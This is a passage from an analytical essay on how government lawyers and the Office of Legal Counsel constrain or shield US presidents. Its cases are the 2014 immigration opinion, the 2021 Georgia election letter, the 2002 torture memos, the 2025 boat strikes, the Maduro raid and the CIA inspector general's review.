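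OLC reasoned that DHS had to choose whom to remove, because about 11.3 million people were in the country unlawfully and the department had the money to remove fewer than 400,000 a year. OLC then set four limits on that choice. DHS had to rely on considerations within its expertise, such as its resources. It could not use its discretion to rewrite the statute, and it could not adopt a policy so extreme that it amounted to giving up its duties. It should also leave its officers room to decide each case individually.

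The two groups of parents differed on the second limit. The immigration statute made some provision for citizens and permanent residents to live with their families, so OLC could present the programme for their parents as temporary help in line with what Congress wanted. It found no similar support for the parents of DACA recipients, whose children were in the country only because DHS had chosen not to remove them. One contributor to a symposium on Balkinization (2014) saw some appeal in this approach because it answered critics who said Obama was making policy without regard to the statute.

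Obama announced his plan the next day without the second programme, the part of his administration's request that the lawyers had refused. Nobody is known to have threatened to resign.

OLC's refusal to approve deferred action for DACA parents seems to have been more than a formality. Legomsky (2014), in *Why Can't Deferred Action Be Given to Parents of the Dreamers?*, praised most of the opinion but said that OLC had invented the premise behind its refusal "out of thin air". He thought the programme for DACA parents was lawful, so OLC turned down a proposal that a serious immigration scholar would have been willing to defend, the opposite of what Ackerman would predict. Blackman (2014), in *On Denial of Deferrals for DACA Parents*, thought the limitation important because DACA parents had no route to legal status, so deferral would not have been a temporary step towards it.

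Obama also met the test proposed earlier, because he changed only the part of the plan that his lawyers called illegal. His opponents disliked both programmes and gave him no credit for dropping one, while many of his allies wanted both. He therefore had little political reason to divide the plan exactly where OLC did.

A less flattering explanation is that Obama may have been glad to give up the smaller and weaker programme to protect the larger one. He knew that his opponents would sue, and he published the opinion. Legal approval is more persuasive when it comes with a rejection, as in Posner's example of the ten surveillance plans. David Martin, another contributor to the symposium on Balkinization (2014), observed that by approving one programme and rejecting the other, OLC "ostensibly proves the bona fides" of its claim that there are limits.

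It is hard to choose between these explanations without knowing how much Obama wanted the second programme. His own counsel joined in asking about it, which suggests some interest, though perhaps not much. Even if the refusal was useful to him, that was only because OLC would not say yes to everything. The people who would have qualified for the second programme still got nothing.

The approved programme also failed. A federal court in Texas blocked it before it began, an appeals court agreed, and in 2016 the Supreme Court divided four to four, which left the block in place. *The Practice of Executive Constitutionalism* notes that the appeals court contradicted OLC's reasoning without directly addressing OLC's opinion. The judges here were stricter than the president's lawyers, who had told him the larger programme was lawful.

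OLC withdrew the whole opinion in 2020 on the orders of Attorney General William Barr, who wanted to give DHS as much room as possible to reconsider DACA. An editor's note on the opinion says he did so "without regard to the merits". The withdrawal removed OLC's refusal as well as its approval. A limit that the executive branch sets for itself can thus disappear without anyone deciding it was wrong.

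### The letter to Georgia, January 2021

After President Trump lost the November 2020 election, he wanted the Justice Department to say that fraud might have changed the result. Attorney General William Barr said publicly on 1 December that the department had found no fraud on that scale, and he left office before Christmas. Jeffrey Rosen became acting attorney general, with Richard Donoghue as his deputy. According to Donoghue's handwritten notes of a 27 December call, Trump asked them to say that the election was corrupt and leave the rest to him and Republican members of Congress.

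Jeffrey Clark, who ran the department's environment division and was temporarily in charge of its civil division, was willing to do what Rosen and Donoghue would not. On 28 December he sent them a draft letter to Georgia's governor and legislative leaders. In the draft, the department claimed to have found significant concerns that might have affected the outcome in several states, and it urged Georgia's legislature to meet and consider choosing different electors. Investigators had found nothing to support the claim. Donoghue replied the same day that there was no chance he would sign the letter, and Rosen also refused.

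Trump responded by trying to replace Rosen, whose signature he needed. On Sunday 3 January, Clark told Rosen that the president intended to make Clark acting attorney general that day. Congress was due to count the electoral votes three days later.

Donoghue arranged a call with the heads of the department's divisions, and those he reached said they would resign if Clark took over. That evening he and Rosen argued with Clark in front of Trump in the Oval Office for more than two hours. Steven Engel, the head of OLC, took their side, as did the White House counsel, Pat Cipollone, and his deputy, Patrick Philbin, who had stood by Ashcroft's hospital bed in 2004.

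Rosen, Donoghue and Engel described the meeting to a House committee in June 2022. Trump asked what he had to lose by appointing Clark. Donoghue told him the senior officials would leave at once and hundreds of others might follow within days. Engel said Clark would be "leading a graveyard" and warned that nobody would pay attention to the letter, because the story would be that Trump had gone through attorneys general until he found an environmental lawyer to sign it. Trump kept Rosen, and the letter never went out.

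Most of this account comes from people who won the argument and had reason to be proud of it. Clark declined to answer most of the committee's questions. But the draft letter, the e-mails in which officials refused to sign it, and Donoghue's notes were all written at the time, and the witnesses agreed on the main points.

Trump badly wanted to stay in office, so giving up the letter was a real concession. It is less clear whether the law was the reason. Rosen and Donoghue objected partly because the department had found no such fraud, and partly because the states choose their electors and it is not the department's role to tell them to choose again. Honest officials would presumably have refused to sign a false letter even if no law forbade it.

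Engel's warning also gave Trump a practical reason to stop. The letter could help him only if people in Georgia believed that it represented the Justice Department's findings, and few would if the department's leaders resigned over it. In 2004 the NSA would have kept collecting data whatever Comey did, but in 2021 the resignations would have destroyed the credibility that Trump wanted from the department.

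After the Justice Department's lawyers blocked the letter, Trump kept trying to overturn the election in a way that did not require their cooperation. He continued to press Vice President Mike Pence to reject or delay electoral votes on 6 January, relying on John Eastman, a law professor outside the government. Pence's own lawyer told him he had no such power, and Pence refused.

### What did the successful objectors have?

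| | Surveillance, 2004 | Libya, 2011 | Immigration, 2014 | Georgia letter, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Were the senior lawyers united? | Yes at the Justice Department; the White House counsel disagreed | No | No known dissent from OLC's answer | Yes, except Clark |
| Could the president use another lawyer? | Yes, and he did for a time | Yes, and he did | None is known to have offered | Yes, Clark |
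| Did officials threaten to resign? | Yes, including the FBI director | Not as far as is known | Not as far as is known | Yes, many |
| Did the plan need a lawyer's signature? | Yes, by the president's own procedure | No | Not formally, but he published the opinion | Yes, for the letter |
| What happened? | Bush narrowed the programme | The bombing continued | Obama dropped one programme | Trump dropped the letter |

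Four cases cannot show which of these conditions mattered most, especially since several occur together. In both 2004 and 2021, the Justice Department's leaders were united, they threatened to resign, and the plan called for a signature. In 2011 none of this was true. To separate the effects, a researcher would need a case in which the plan called for a signature but no one threatened to resign, or one in which officials threatened to resign from a divided department.

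Still, the president had another lawyer to turn to in three of the four cases in the table, so the lack of one cannot explain why presidents gave way. The difference was how much that lawyer's approval could help him. Koh was a respected scholar who had long argued for a larger role for Congress in decisions about war, which made it awkward to dismiss his opinion as a favour to the president. Gonzales could provide a signature but could not persuade Justice Department officials to stay. Clark's signature would have been of little use once everyone around him had left.

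Unity among the objecting lawyers matters partly because, when respected lawyers disagree, a president who picks the answer he prefers can say he is settling a real dispute, and he may be right. An official who resigned over Libya would have had to explain why Koh's view was intolerable and not just mistaken. When the objectors agree, any lawyer who takes the other side looks like someone the president sought out for that answer.

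A required signature helps the objectors in another way. In 2004 the programme would expire on a certain day unless somebody signed, so the lawyers could object by not signing, and the White House had to find a way around them. In Libya the aircraft were already flying, and the operation could continue past the sixtieth day without anyone's signature. Krass and Johnson therefore had to persuade Obama to stop a war, which is much harder than declining to approve one.

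But a president can usually change who signs. Bush's own authorisations, not a statute, called for the attorney general to certify STELLAR WIND, and when Comey refused, Gonzales signed instead. The programme continued on 11 March, though the White House had to act openly in front of the people who knew about it, when it would have preferred to act quietly.

### When does a threat to resign work?

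The threat of mass resignation worked in 2004 and 2021 because replacing the first objector would not have stopped the others from leaving. Nixon lost two senior officials in 1973, but the third in line carried out his order. Trump dismissed Sally Yates in 2017 within hours of her refusal to defend his travel order, and her successor defended it. In January 2021, by contrast, Donoghue told Trump before he acted that the division heads would resign too, so appointing one willing lawyer would not have been enough to staff the department.

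Officials also made these threats in private, so the president could give way with less political damage. Bush could change the programme on 12 March without admitting that anything had been wrong, and most Americans did not learn of the confrontation for years. If Comey had resigned first and explained himself afterwards, Bush would already have suffered most of the political damage and would have had less reason to change course.

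A successful threat to resign leaves everyone in office and may leave no public trace, which makes such cases hard to count. Failed threats, which end in a resignation or dismissal, are much easier to find. The known record could therefore understate how often threats work. It could also overstate how often lawyers are willing to make them, since historians notice Comey but not a deputy who had doubts and signed anyway.

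Threatening to resign can also hurt a lawyer's chances of promotion, as ambitious lawyers in the department could see from what happened to Philbin. He was later a candidate for principal deputy solicitor general, one of the best legal jobs in the government. Comey understood that Cheney's office had opposed the appointment because of what Philbin did in 2004, and that Gonzales, by then attorney general, chose not to fight for it.

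### Law or political cost?

One way to separate the effects of the legal objection and the threatened resignations is to imagine the episode without each. Suppose that in March 2004 Goldsmith had concluded that the bulk internet collection was lawful. Comey would have had no reason to refuse his signature, nobody would have threatened to resign, and Bush would have renewed the programme unchanged. Suppose instead that Goldsmith objected, but that Bush could have lost his attorney general and FBI director without embarrassment. He had already gone ahead once despite the objection, so he would probably have continued. On this reasoning, he changed the programme only because he faced both the objection and the prospect of embarrassing resignations.

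That counts as legal constraint by Bradley and Morrison's definition, since the resignations threatened Bush only because the lawyers thought he was breaking the law. The threat arose when a few lawyers read a statute and decided they could not sign. Pollsters could not have warned him of it, because the public did not know about the programme.

Obama faced no real consequences for continuing to bomb Libya despite legal objections. Members of Congress objected in legal terms but would not vote to stop the bombing, and the lawyers who disagreed with him stayed in their jobs. This fits the view that law does little to constrain a determined president unless somebody is willing to impose consequences for ignoring it.

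The immigration opinion is the only one of the four cases in which the president seems to have accepted a refusal without contesting it, and probably the one in which he gave up the least. He expected to defend the plan in court, where a written OLC opinion against part of it would have greatly helped the challengers. That expectation was a legal constraint that worked through self-interest, and it would have been much weaker if the programme had been secret or if nobody had been able to sue.

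The law's influence is hardest to separate from other influences in January 2021. Respect for law certainly moved some of the people who threatened to resign, but so did respect for the truth and for the department's reputation. Trump's question about what he had to lose suggests that he was thinking about consequences. If so, the lawyers stopped him because their resignations would have hurt him, and they could threaten to resign only while they held jobs that he had given them and could take away.

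## What does legal approval do for the officials who carry out an order?

A president needs other people to carry out his orders, and some of them could go to prison for doing so. Interrogators, pilots and commanders therefore want assurance from government lawyers that nobody will prosecute them later. An opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) makes prosecution very unlikely. John Rizzo, a former general counsel of the CIA, called this protection a "golden shield."

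### How the legal shield works

Suppose a superior orders an intelligence officer to do something that a criminal statute may forbid. The officer's agency describes the plan to OLC, which replies that it is lawful. If a new administration later decides that OLC was wrong, it can withdraw the opinion and stop the practice, but it will struggle to convict the officer for what he did while the opinion stood.

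*The Venezuela Boat Strikes and the Justice Department's Golden Shield*, a post in Jack Goldsmith and Robert Bauer's newsletter Executive Functions, explains why approval from the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) protects officials who carry out an order. OLC interprets the law for the executive branch on the attorney general's behalf, so it has the authority to tell an agency whether an action is lawful. Under a doctrine called entrapment by estoppel, the government violates due process if it prosecutes someone who reasonably relied on an authorised official's assurance that his conduct was lawful, even if the assurance was mistaken. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), for example, the Supreme Court reversed the convictions of witnesses who had refused to answer a state commission's questions because the commission had told them they could.

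The new administration's prosecutors also have a reason to leave the officer alone. If they charged people for relying on OLC's past opinions, officials would stop trusting its opinions, including the correct ones, and might stop asking for them. The new attorney general will also want officials to feel safe relying on opinions from his own OLC.

Legal approval does not fully protect officials. Rebecca Ingber, a former State Department lawyer, told The Intercept (*Secret Boat Strike Memo Justifies Killings By Claiming the Target Is Drugs*) that an OLC opinion does not itself confer immunity, although good-faith reliance on one would be a significant hurdle for prosecutors. An officer who hid facts from OLC, or went further than it approved, has a much weaker defence. OLC opinions also do not bind foreign courts. In 2009 an Italian court convicted 23 Americans in absentia, nearly all of them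 CIA officers, for abducting a cleric in Milan.

### Why the shield gives lawyers power and makes them worth replacing

Because officials want this protection, OLC can obstruct a plan without persuading the president. He outranks OLC and can declare the plan lawful himself, but that reassures a nervous subordinate less than OLC's approval would. According to Executive Functions, every White House acting close to a criminal prohibition has preferred a supportive Justice Department opinion to the president's own approval. A later attorney general has an institutional interest in honouring the department's opinions, and much less interest in honouring the approval of a president who wanted the action.

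Officials' demand for legal approval also gives a president a reason to appoint lawyers who will agree with him. One favourable opinion can protect everyone from the cabinet secretary to the drone pilot, so the president can fill one post with a lawyer willing to write it instead of reassuring hundreds of worried people one by one.

In April 2024, the Supreme Court heard *Trump v. United States*, about the prosecution of Donald Trump for trying to overturn the 2020 election. Michael Dreeben, arguing for the special counsel, said presidents did not need immunity from prosecution, partly because entrapment by estoppel would already protect a president whose attorney general had told him his actions were lawful. Justice Samuel Alito asked whether this would encourage presidents to choose attorneys general who would reliably say so. Dreeben replied that the Senate has to confirm the attorney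 general. This only partly answers Alito's question, because an acting attorney general can give the same advice without Senate confirmation for the post.

### What presidential immunity changes

The Court ruled 6–3 for Trump on 1 July 2024. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a former president has absolute immunity from prosecution for using his core constitutional powers, and at least presumptive immunity for his other official acts. Prosecutors can overcome the presumption only by showing that the charge would pose no danger of intruding on the executive branch's authority and functions. A president has no immunity for unofficial acts, but judges may not examine his motives when they decide which acts are official. The Court held Trump absolutely immune for his discussions with Justice Department officials, including his threat to replace Jeffrey Rosen when Rosen would not send the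 letter to Georgia.

On Dreeben's theory, a president who feared prosecution would have had a personal reason to get the Justice Department's approval. After the ruling, he needs it much less. His subordinates gained no immunity, because it belongs only to presidents. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned that a president who ordered Navy commandos to assassinate a rival would be immune. Roberts thought the dissenters greatly exaggerated what the Court had done. But even if Sotomayor was right, the commandos could still face a murder charge.

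Presidents therefore now need legal approval mainly to get other people to act. This could lower the quality of the advice they want, because a president who no longer risks prosecution himself may care only whether OLC's opinion will satisfy his subordinates, not whether it is right.

The president can also offer officials pardons. Executive Functions predicts that Trump will pardon hundreds and possibly thousands of people before he leaves office, in case a Democratic successor does not respect his OLC's opinions. The president can only pardon offences that have already happened, so an official who acts in the hope of a pardon has to trust him to grant it. An OLC opinion gives the official some protection before acting.

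| Protection | Whom it covers | When it becomes available | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLC opinion | Officials who reasonably relied on it | Before they act | Conduct OLC did not approve; foreign prosecutions |
| Presidential immunity | Presidents and former presidents | Automatically, for official acts | Unofficial acts; everyone else |
| Pardon | Anyone the president chooses | After the offence | State charges; foreign prosecutions |

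### The interrogation opinions of August 2002

The CIA captured Abu Zubaydah, whom it believed to be a senior al Qaeda figure, in Pakistan in March 2002. It wanted to interrogate him with methods that included waterboarding, which makes a person feel he is drowning. Under federal law, an American official who tortures someone abroad can go to prison for up to 20 years, or face execution if the victim dies. The agency's lawyers asked the Justice Department to promise in advance that it would not prosecute. Michael Chertoff, who led the department's criminal division, refused, and OLC's opinions became the agency's main protection.

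Jay Bybee, then head of OLC, signed two opinions on 1 August 2002, and John Yoo did most of the drafting. One was a broad opinion for the White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, that interpreted the torture statute. The other was a classified opinion for Rizzo that approved ten techniques for use on Abu Zubaydah.

The statute defines torture as an act "specifically intended to inflict severe physical or mental pain or suffering." In the broad opinion, Bybee and Yoo narrowed this in several ways:

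- **Physical pain** had to match the pain of serious injury, "such as organ failure, impairment of bodily function, or even death." They took this standard from statutes about emergency medical care.
- **Mental suffering** had to involve psychological harm that lasted for months or years.
- **Intent** meant that causing severe pain had to be the interrogator's objective. Knowing that he would cause it was not enough.
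- **Presidential power** meant that Congress could not forbid interrogations the president had ordered in wartime. An interrogator might also plead necessity or self-defence.

The opinion thus gave an interrogator several possible defences. If a court found that the pain was severe, he could deny that he had intended to cause it, and if that failed, he could invoke the president's authority. The Justice Department's ethics investigators later noted that Yoo added the passages on presidential power and defences after Chertoff had refused to promise not to prosecute. The opinion did not mention *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the leading Supreme Court decision against a president who claimed wartime power in defiance of Congress. A lawyer who wanted to warn the president about his legal risks would almost certainly have cited it.

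The CIA waited for the classified opinion and began waterboarding Abu Zubaydah within days. It did so at least 83 times that month.

### How OLC withdrew its reasoning and kept its approval

As head of OLC, Goldsmith concluded that the broad opinion was badly reasoned. He withdrew it in June 2004, after photographs of abuse at the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq had appeared and the opinion had leaked. He submitted his resignation at the same time. In his memoir, *The Terror Presidency* (2007), he explained that the timing made it hard for the White House to reverse the withdrawal, because a reversal would have made it look as if he had resigned in protest.

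The CIA had suspended its harsh techniques earlier that month while officials reviewed their legality. The suspension was short. Goldsmith had not withdrawn the classified opinion, and in July Attorney General John Ashcroft assured the agency that nine of the ten techniques were lawful, leaving out waterboarding.

Daniel Levin, the acting head of OLC, published a replacement for the broad opinion on 30 December 2004. He rejected the comparison with organ failure and dropped the argument about presidential power as unnecessary. But he added in a footnote that OLC had reviewed its earlier opinions on the treatment of detainees and did not think their conclusions would change under his standard, so interrogators kept their protection.

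In May 2005, Steven Bradbury, Levin's successor, signed three secret opinions. He approved waterboarding and the other techniques, separately and in combination, and found that they did not break the international ban on cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. James Comey, the deputy attorney general, objected to the opinion on combining techniques but could not stop it. The next month, President Bush nominated Bradbury to lead OLC permanently. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that Bradbury wrote what the White House wanted to get the job.

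Although OLC usually approved what the CIA requested, it could have stopped the interrogation programme by refusing. By 2005, OLC had abandoned much of its original reasoning but still approved nearly everything it had approved before, which looks like ratification. The CIA did stop, however, when its legal protection became doubtful, in 2004 and again after Congress passed the Detainee Treatment Act of 2005. Mortenson uses the second stoppage against Posner and Vermeule. The CIA got its new assurances in July 2007, when OLC approved six techniques that did not include waterboarding.

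### Nobody could be held responsible

President Obama told interrogators in January 2009 to stop relying on these opinions. His attorney general, Eric Holder, had called Bush-era practices unlawful and promised a "reckoning." But when Holder ordered an investigation that August, he said the department would not prosecute anyone who had acted in good faith and within OLC's guidance. Executive Functions notes that he never explained this decision.

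Congress had also given interrogators a legal defence in the Detainee Treatment Act. The defence applied if the government had authorised their methods and a person of ordinary sense would not have known the methods were unlawful. The Act made good-faith reliance on a lawyer's advice an important factor in deciding whether such a person would have known.

John Durham, the prosecutor whom Holder put in charge, reviewed the treatment of 101 detainees and fully investigated two deaths. Holder closed the inquiry in August 2012 without charges and said there was not enough admissible evidence for a conviction. The legal protection that OLC's guidance gave officials cannot fully explain the lack of charges, because Durham was free to examine conduct that went beyond that guidance, some of which the CIA's inspector general had reported in 2004.

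Some people further from the approved programme did go to prison. In 2006 a jury convicted David Passaro, a CIA contractor, of assaulting an Afghan detainee who later died. As The Intercept points out, courts-martial convicted low-ranking guards at Abu Ghraib, while Bush and his senior officials faced no legal consequences.

The lawyers also escaped punishment. In 2009 the department's Office of Professional Responsibility concluded that Yoo had committed intentional professional misconduct and that Bybee had recklessly disregarded his duty to give candid advice. David Margolis, a senior career official, overruled the office in January 2010, saying its investigators had not applied a clear, established standard. He also thought Yoo had sincerely held his extreme view of presidential power. He found that both lawyers had shown poor judgement but declined to refer them to their state bars.

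Interrogators could argue that they relied on their lawyers' advice, and the lawyers could argue that they believed it was correct. If both defences succeed, it is almost impossible to punish anyone for an illegal programme approved by a sincere lawyer with extreme views. A president who wants such a programme would therefore do better to appoint that kind of lawyer than a cynical one.

### The boat strikes

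On 25 July 2025, President Trump directed the Pentagon to use force against foreign criminal groups that his administration had designated as terrorists. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an order on 5 August for lethal strikes on boats suspected of smuggling drugs, and the military carried out the first ones on 2 September. OLC issued its written opinion on 5 September. These dates come from *Opinion & Order* (Engelmayer, 2026), a federal judge's ruling in a lawsuit over the opinion's release.

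Government lawyers doubted the plan well before the first strike, according to The Intercept's sources. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, told the outlet there had been legal and policy objections, potentially from the Joint Staff and Southern Command, which oversees operations in the region. He thought these objections led to both the presidential directive telling the Pentagon to prepare the strikes anyway and the OLC opinion, which he called a "permission slip." Hegseth had already dismissed the top judge advocates of the Army and the Air Force in February. Several officials suggested that he dismissed an admiral in August for raising concerns about the strikes. The Pentagon denied this.

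A lawyers' working group with members from the White House and several agencies also took part, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Rights Groups Demand Legal Memo on Trump’s Executions of Alleged Drug Smugglers*. It resembles the informal groups that Renan describes. Such a group can leave out the people most likely to object, and it is unclear whether any of the doubters belonged to this one.

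OLC's opinion remains classified, but officials told The Intercept that OLC considers the United States to be in an armed conflict with the cartels and treats the drugs on the boats as military targets, because selling them pays for the cartels' side of the war. The people on board then count as collateral damage. OLC also reportedly concluded that the operation falls outside the War Powers Resolution and that the personnel involved are immune from prosecution.

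The Justice Department defends the strikes as complying with the law of armed conflict. Its spokesperson told The Intercept that the orders are therefore lawful, and that military personnel must obey lawful orders and cannot be prosecuted for doing so. This defence depends on the claim that there is an armed conflict. Critics answer that drug smuggling is a crime, not an armed attack, and that the military may not kill civilians merely because it suspects them of a crime. One senator who read the legal opinion thought it "would not constrain any use of force anywhere in the world", according to the ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration’s Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes*.

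For military officers, the opinion also resolves a conflict of duties. They must obey their superiors but refuse a patently illegal order, such as an order to murder a civilian. An officer who thinks that a strike might be murder risks punishment whether he obeys or refuses. Executive Functions argues that the conflict disappears once OLC has called the strikes lawful. The officer can hardly call an order patently illegal when the government's most authoritative legal office has approved it.

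The opinion's date complicates this account, because OLC issued it three days after the first strike. The Intercept implies that OLC produced it while the strikes were still only proposals, but people who took part in the first strike could not have relied on it. Those people may have had a draft or oral advice. If they did not, their superiors were willing to start without the opinion's protection, which would suggest that it mattered less than critics assume. During the first strike, on 2 September, the military also fired on the boat a second time and killed two survivors. The White House said that the admiral in charge had acted lawfully. But the Pentagon's law of war manual uses firing on shipwrecked people as an example of a clearly illegal order, so an opinion about attacking boatloads of drugs may not protect whoever carried out the second attack.

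In December 2025, former federal ethics officials asked the Justice Department to investigate the opinion, according to the Washington Examiner's *ACLU sues DOJ for 'immediate' release of legal opinion*. Margolis's 2010 decision suggests that investigators would have to prove more than bad reasoning.

### Can a shield stay secret?

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Constitutional Rights sued to obtain the legal opinion on the boat strikes. On 30 September 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer rejected two of the government's main reasons for withholding it, that it was confidential legal advice and that it was part of the government's internal deliberations. He found that the Pentagon had treated the opinion as its "effective law and policy" on the strikes (ACLU, *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo*, 2026). He wrote that officials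 had repeatedly cited the opinion, "and it only", as setting the strikes' legal limits (Common Dreams, *Federal Judge Rejects Trump's Rationale for Hiding Memo on 'Cold-Blooded Murder'*). Common Dreams reported that the military had by then carried out 70 strikes and killed at least 234 people.

The government's remaining argument relied on a privilege for communications with the president and his close advisers. It can lose this privilege by sharing the document more widely for other purposes. Engelmayer therefore ordered it to tell him, confidentially if it wished, who had seen the opinion, when and why. The government objected that circulation inside the executive branch could never waive the privilege. On 27 October, Engelmayer called its arguments "baseless" and gave it another fourteen days, according to ABC Color's *Un juez de EE.UU. exige aclarar quién accedió al informe* (2026).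 The government filed a further sworn declaration on 10 November, the ACLU's docket shows. He was still considering the claim in early December, CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege* reported. By then, the Justice Department had claimed the same privilege for its analysis approving Trump's acceptance of a jumbo jet from Qatar.

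The government has to say that only people close to the president have seen its legal opinion on the boat strikes if it wants to keep the opinion secret, but it also has to tell the people who fire the missiles that they can rely on it if it wants to protect them. Engelmayer noticed this tension, writing that a commander's need to know the legal limits of his authority "does not make him a presidential adviser", according to ABC News' *US could be forced to release legal justification for boat strikes* (2026). He added that a commander could follow the opinion without having seen it if someone had passed on its main conclusions.

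A commander who hears only a summary of an OLC opinion can probably still claim that he relied on it. But he can't tell whether OLC had the right facts, attached conditions or hedged its answer. He has to trust his superiors' account of the advice that is supposed to protect him if their order turns out to be unlawful.

### The opinion on seizing Maduro

On 3 January 2026, American forces bombed targets in Venezuela, raided a fort in Caracas and captured President Nicolás Maduro, whom prosecutors had charged with drug trafficking. OLC had approved the operation on 23 December 2025 in a 22-page opinion for the legal adviser to the National Security Council. The Justice Department released a heavily redacted version ten days after the raid.

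T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of OLC, concluded that the president could order troops to help law enforcement officers seize Maduro. The Associated Press (2026) reported that he gave five reasons, including the severity of the charges, the possible need to protect civilians in Venezuela, and the armed resistance the officers would meet. OLC had been told to assume that as many as 200 guards were protecting Maduro "in a literal fort."

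The harder question was whether the operation amounted to a war, which only Congress can declare. Under OLC's test, that depends on the expected nature, scope and duration of the fighting. Just Security's *The Trump Administration’s Theory of Constitutional War Powers* argues that Gaiser combined past opinions and ignored their limits. OLC had approved sending ground troops to Haiti in 1994 partly because no bombardment would precede them, and bombing Libya in 2011 partly because no ground invasion would follow. The Venezuelan operation involved both bombing and ground troops, and Gaiser cited the Libya opinion to support the first and the Haiti opinion to support the second.

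He also expected as many as 75 anti-aircraft sites along the route, but thought that even losing the entire strike force was unlikely to make the operation a war, and compared that loss with the 40,934 casualties he gave for Vietnam. He considered the risk of escalation the most difficult issue, and on it he relied on assurances that the government had no contingency plan for a sustained war or for occupying Venezuela. Just Security observes that relying on the absence of a plan rewards officials for not planning. In 2018 OLC had treated planning to prevent escalation as a point in favour of striking Syria.

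In *This OLC Opinion Is 'Bullshit'*, Maurer (2026), a retired judge advocate, uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for statements made without caring whether they are true. He objects that Gaiser supported key claims almost entirely with OLC's own earlier opinions. Gaiser cited the opinions on Libya and Syria, not the Constitution or any court ruling, to show that the president had constitutional power to order the raid. The criticism is fair, but judges have decided few cases about when a president may use force, and Barron's 2010 guidance tells OLC's lawyers to give great weight to the office's precedents. Maurer also accepts that the opinion's conclusions are not necessarily wrong.

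Gaiser wrote in the opinion that OLC had not reached a definitive conclusion on whether the operation was consistent with international law, although Pompilio (2026), in *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela*, summarised the opinion as finding that it was. Gaiser relied on a 1989 OLC opinion by William Barr for the view that the United Nations Charter does not bind the president as a matter of domestic law. He also admitted that he had no intelligence that Venezuelan weapons would imminently be used against the United States, and that intelligence agencies had difficulty confirming that Maduro personally directed the trafficking.

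These admissions make the opinion more candid than the broad torture opinion of 2002, but not stricter. In several places Gaiser wrote only that the president "likely could conclude" that the operation fell short of war. Just Security takes this to mean that OLC left the decision to the president, although Gaiser stated elsewhere that the president could lawfully order the operation. To the extent that OLC did so, the troops relied on OLC, and OLC relied on the judgement of a president who is probably immune from prosecution for it.

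### Law or only protection?

Officials may seek a legal opinion to obey the law or to protect themselves if they break it. Shortly after the Venezuela raid, before the opinion was released, Executive Functions' *Does It Matter That the Administration Prepared a Legal Opinion on Venezuela?* argued that the opinion's existence proved little. The post cites Abram Chayes, a State Department lawyer under Kennedy, who said that law had been a "moulding factor" in the 1962 naval quarantine of Cuba even though the legal position was controversial. Judging whether law also shaped the Venezuela raid would require knowing which lawyers took part, when they joined, how independent they were and what officials did with their advice.

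Gaiser signed the released opinion one day after a briefing on important facts, although he may have had other briefings. By then, Maurer points out, the military had worked out the target, the aircraft and the hour of the attack, and OLC knew that a refusal could waste months of preparation. Gaiser did set one limit, writing that the government probably could not target Maduro for killing outside the law of armed conflict. But no public evidence suggests that anyone had preferred to kill him, or that the lawyers changed the plan.

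The evidence about the CIA is stronger, because the agency twice stopped using its interrogation techniques when its legal protection became doubtful. Under Bradley and Morrison's definition, the torture statute constrained the interrogators both times, even if they cared only about staying out of prison. It also constrained the president, who could not easily continue the programme without them. But the constraint lasted only until OLC approved the techniques again.

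Even officials who want only protection have a reason, in principle, to want accurate advice. The defense of entrapment by estoppel protects people who reasonably rely on official advice, so an absurd opinion should protect them less than a sound one. Holder weakened that reason when he protected people who had followed opinions he thought were wrong. Officials learned that almost any signed opinion would protect them. A later attorney general who prosecuted officials for relying on a plainly bad opinion would give them a reason to question the next one, but might also discourage them from asking for advice at all.

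## Do inspectors general and the press give legal limits force?

Officials who rely on a secret legal opinion are safest while nobody outside the programme knows what they are doing. Jack Goldsmith, a former head of OLC, argued in *Power and Constraint* (2012) that presidents at war can no longer count on that secrecy. He thought that government lawyers, inspectors general, reporters, advocacy groups and judges had together become an effective check on the president after September 11.

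Inspectors general, officials, reporters and advocacy groups strengthen each other by passing on information. An inspector general can read classified files that a court might never see, an official who knows of the investigation may talk to a reporter, and an advocacy group can learn from the reporter's story which records to sue for. Katyal (2013), reviewing Goldsmith's book in *Stochastic Constraint*, explains that Goldsmith also expected the watching itself to change behaviour. Goldsmith wrote that officials are "much more careful merely by virtue of being watched."

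If he is right, a lawyer's objection can matter even after a president privately overrules it, because investigators may find it in the files years later. But on Mortenson's account of why law matters, such evidence puts pressure on a president only if enough people care about legality.

### The CIA inspector general's report

The CIA inspector general's investigation of interrogations began with reports from inside the agency, not with a leak. In November 2002, the agency's head of operations told the inspector general's office that the CIA was detaining and interrogating terrorists abroad. In January 2003, he passed on an allegation that staff had used unauthorised techniques on a prisoner, Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri. The office also heard that some employees feared the agency was violating human rights. It opened a review that month and completed its report, *Counterterrorism Detention and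 Interrogation Activities*, on 7 May 2004.

The investigators had evidence that OLC had lacked when it approved waterboarding in August 2002. The CIA had told OLC that any repetition of the techniques would not be substantial and that interrogators would pour water onto a cloth in a controlled way. A lawyer from the CIA general counsel's office watched videotapes of the interrogations late that year and reported no departure from OLC's guidance. The inspector general's staff reviewed the tapes in May 2003 and found that interrogators had repeated the waterboarding many times. The tapes showed interrogators continuously pouring large volumes of water, a technique OLC had not approved. The staff also found that the tapes omitted a 21-hour period that included two waterboarding sessions.

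The CIA's lawyer had less reason than the inspector general to look for problems, because his office had helped get the programme approved. He may still have done his honest best.

Discovering these departures did not by itself stop the programme, because the people who could have objected had mostly accepted it. According to the CIA's general counsel, the attorney general knew that interrogators had used the waterboard 119 times on one prisoner and thought OLC's approval covered this. The Justice Department had agreed orally in July 2003 that some departures from the original description were not significant. It also declined to prosecute an officer who had frightened al-Nashiri with an unloaded handgun and a power drill. The CIA had briefed the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees several times, and the general counsel said none had expressed concern.

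The report offers some support for Goldsmith's claim about being watched. CIA officers worried that publicity would seriously damage their reputations, but the programme continued.

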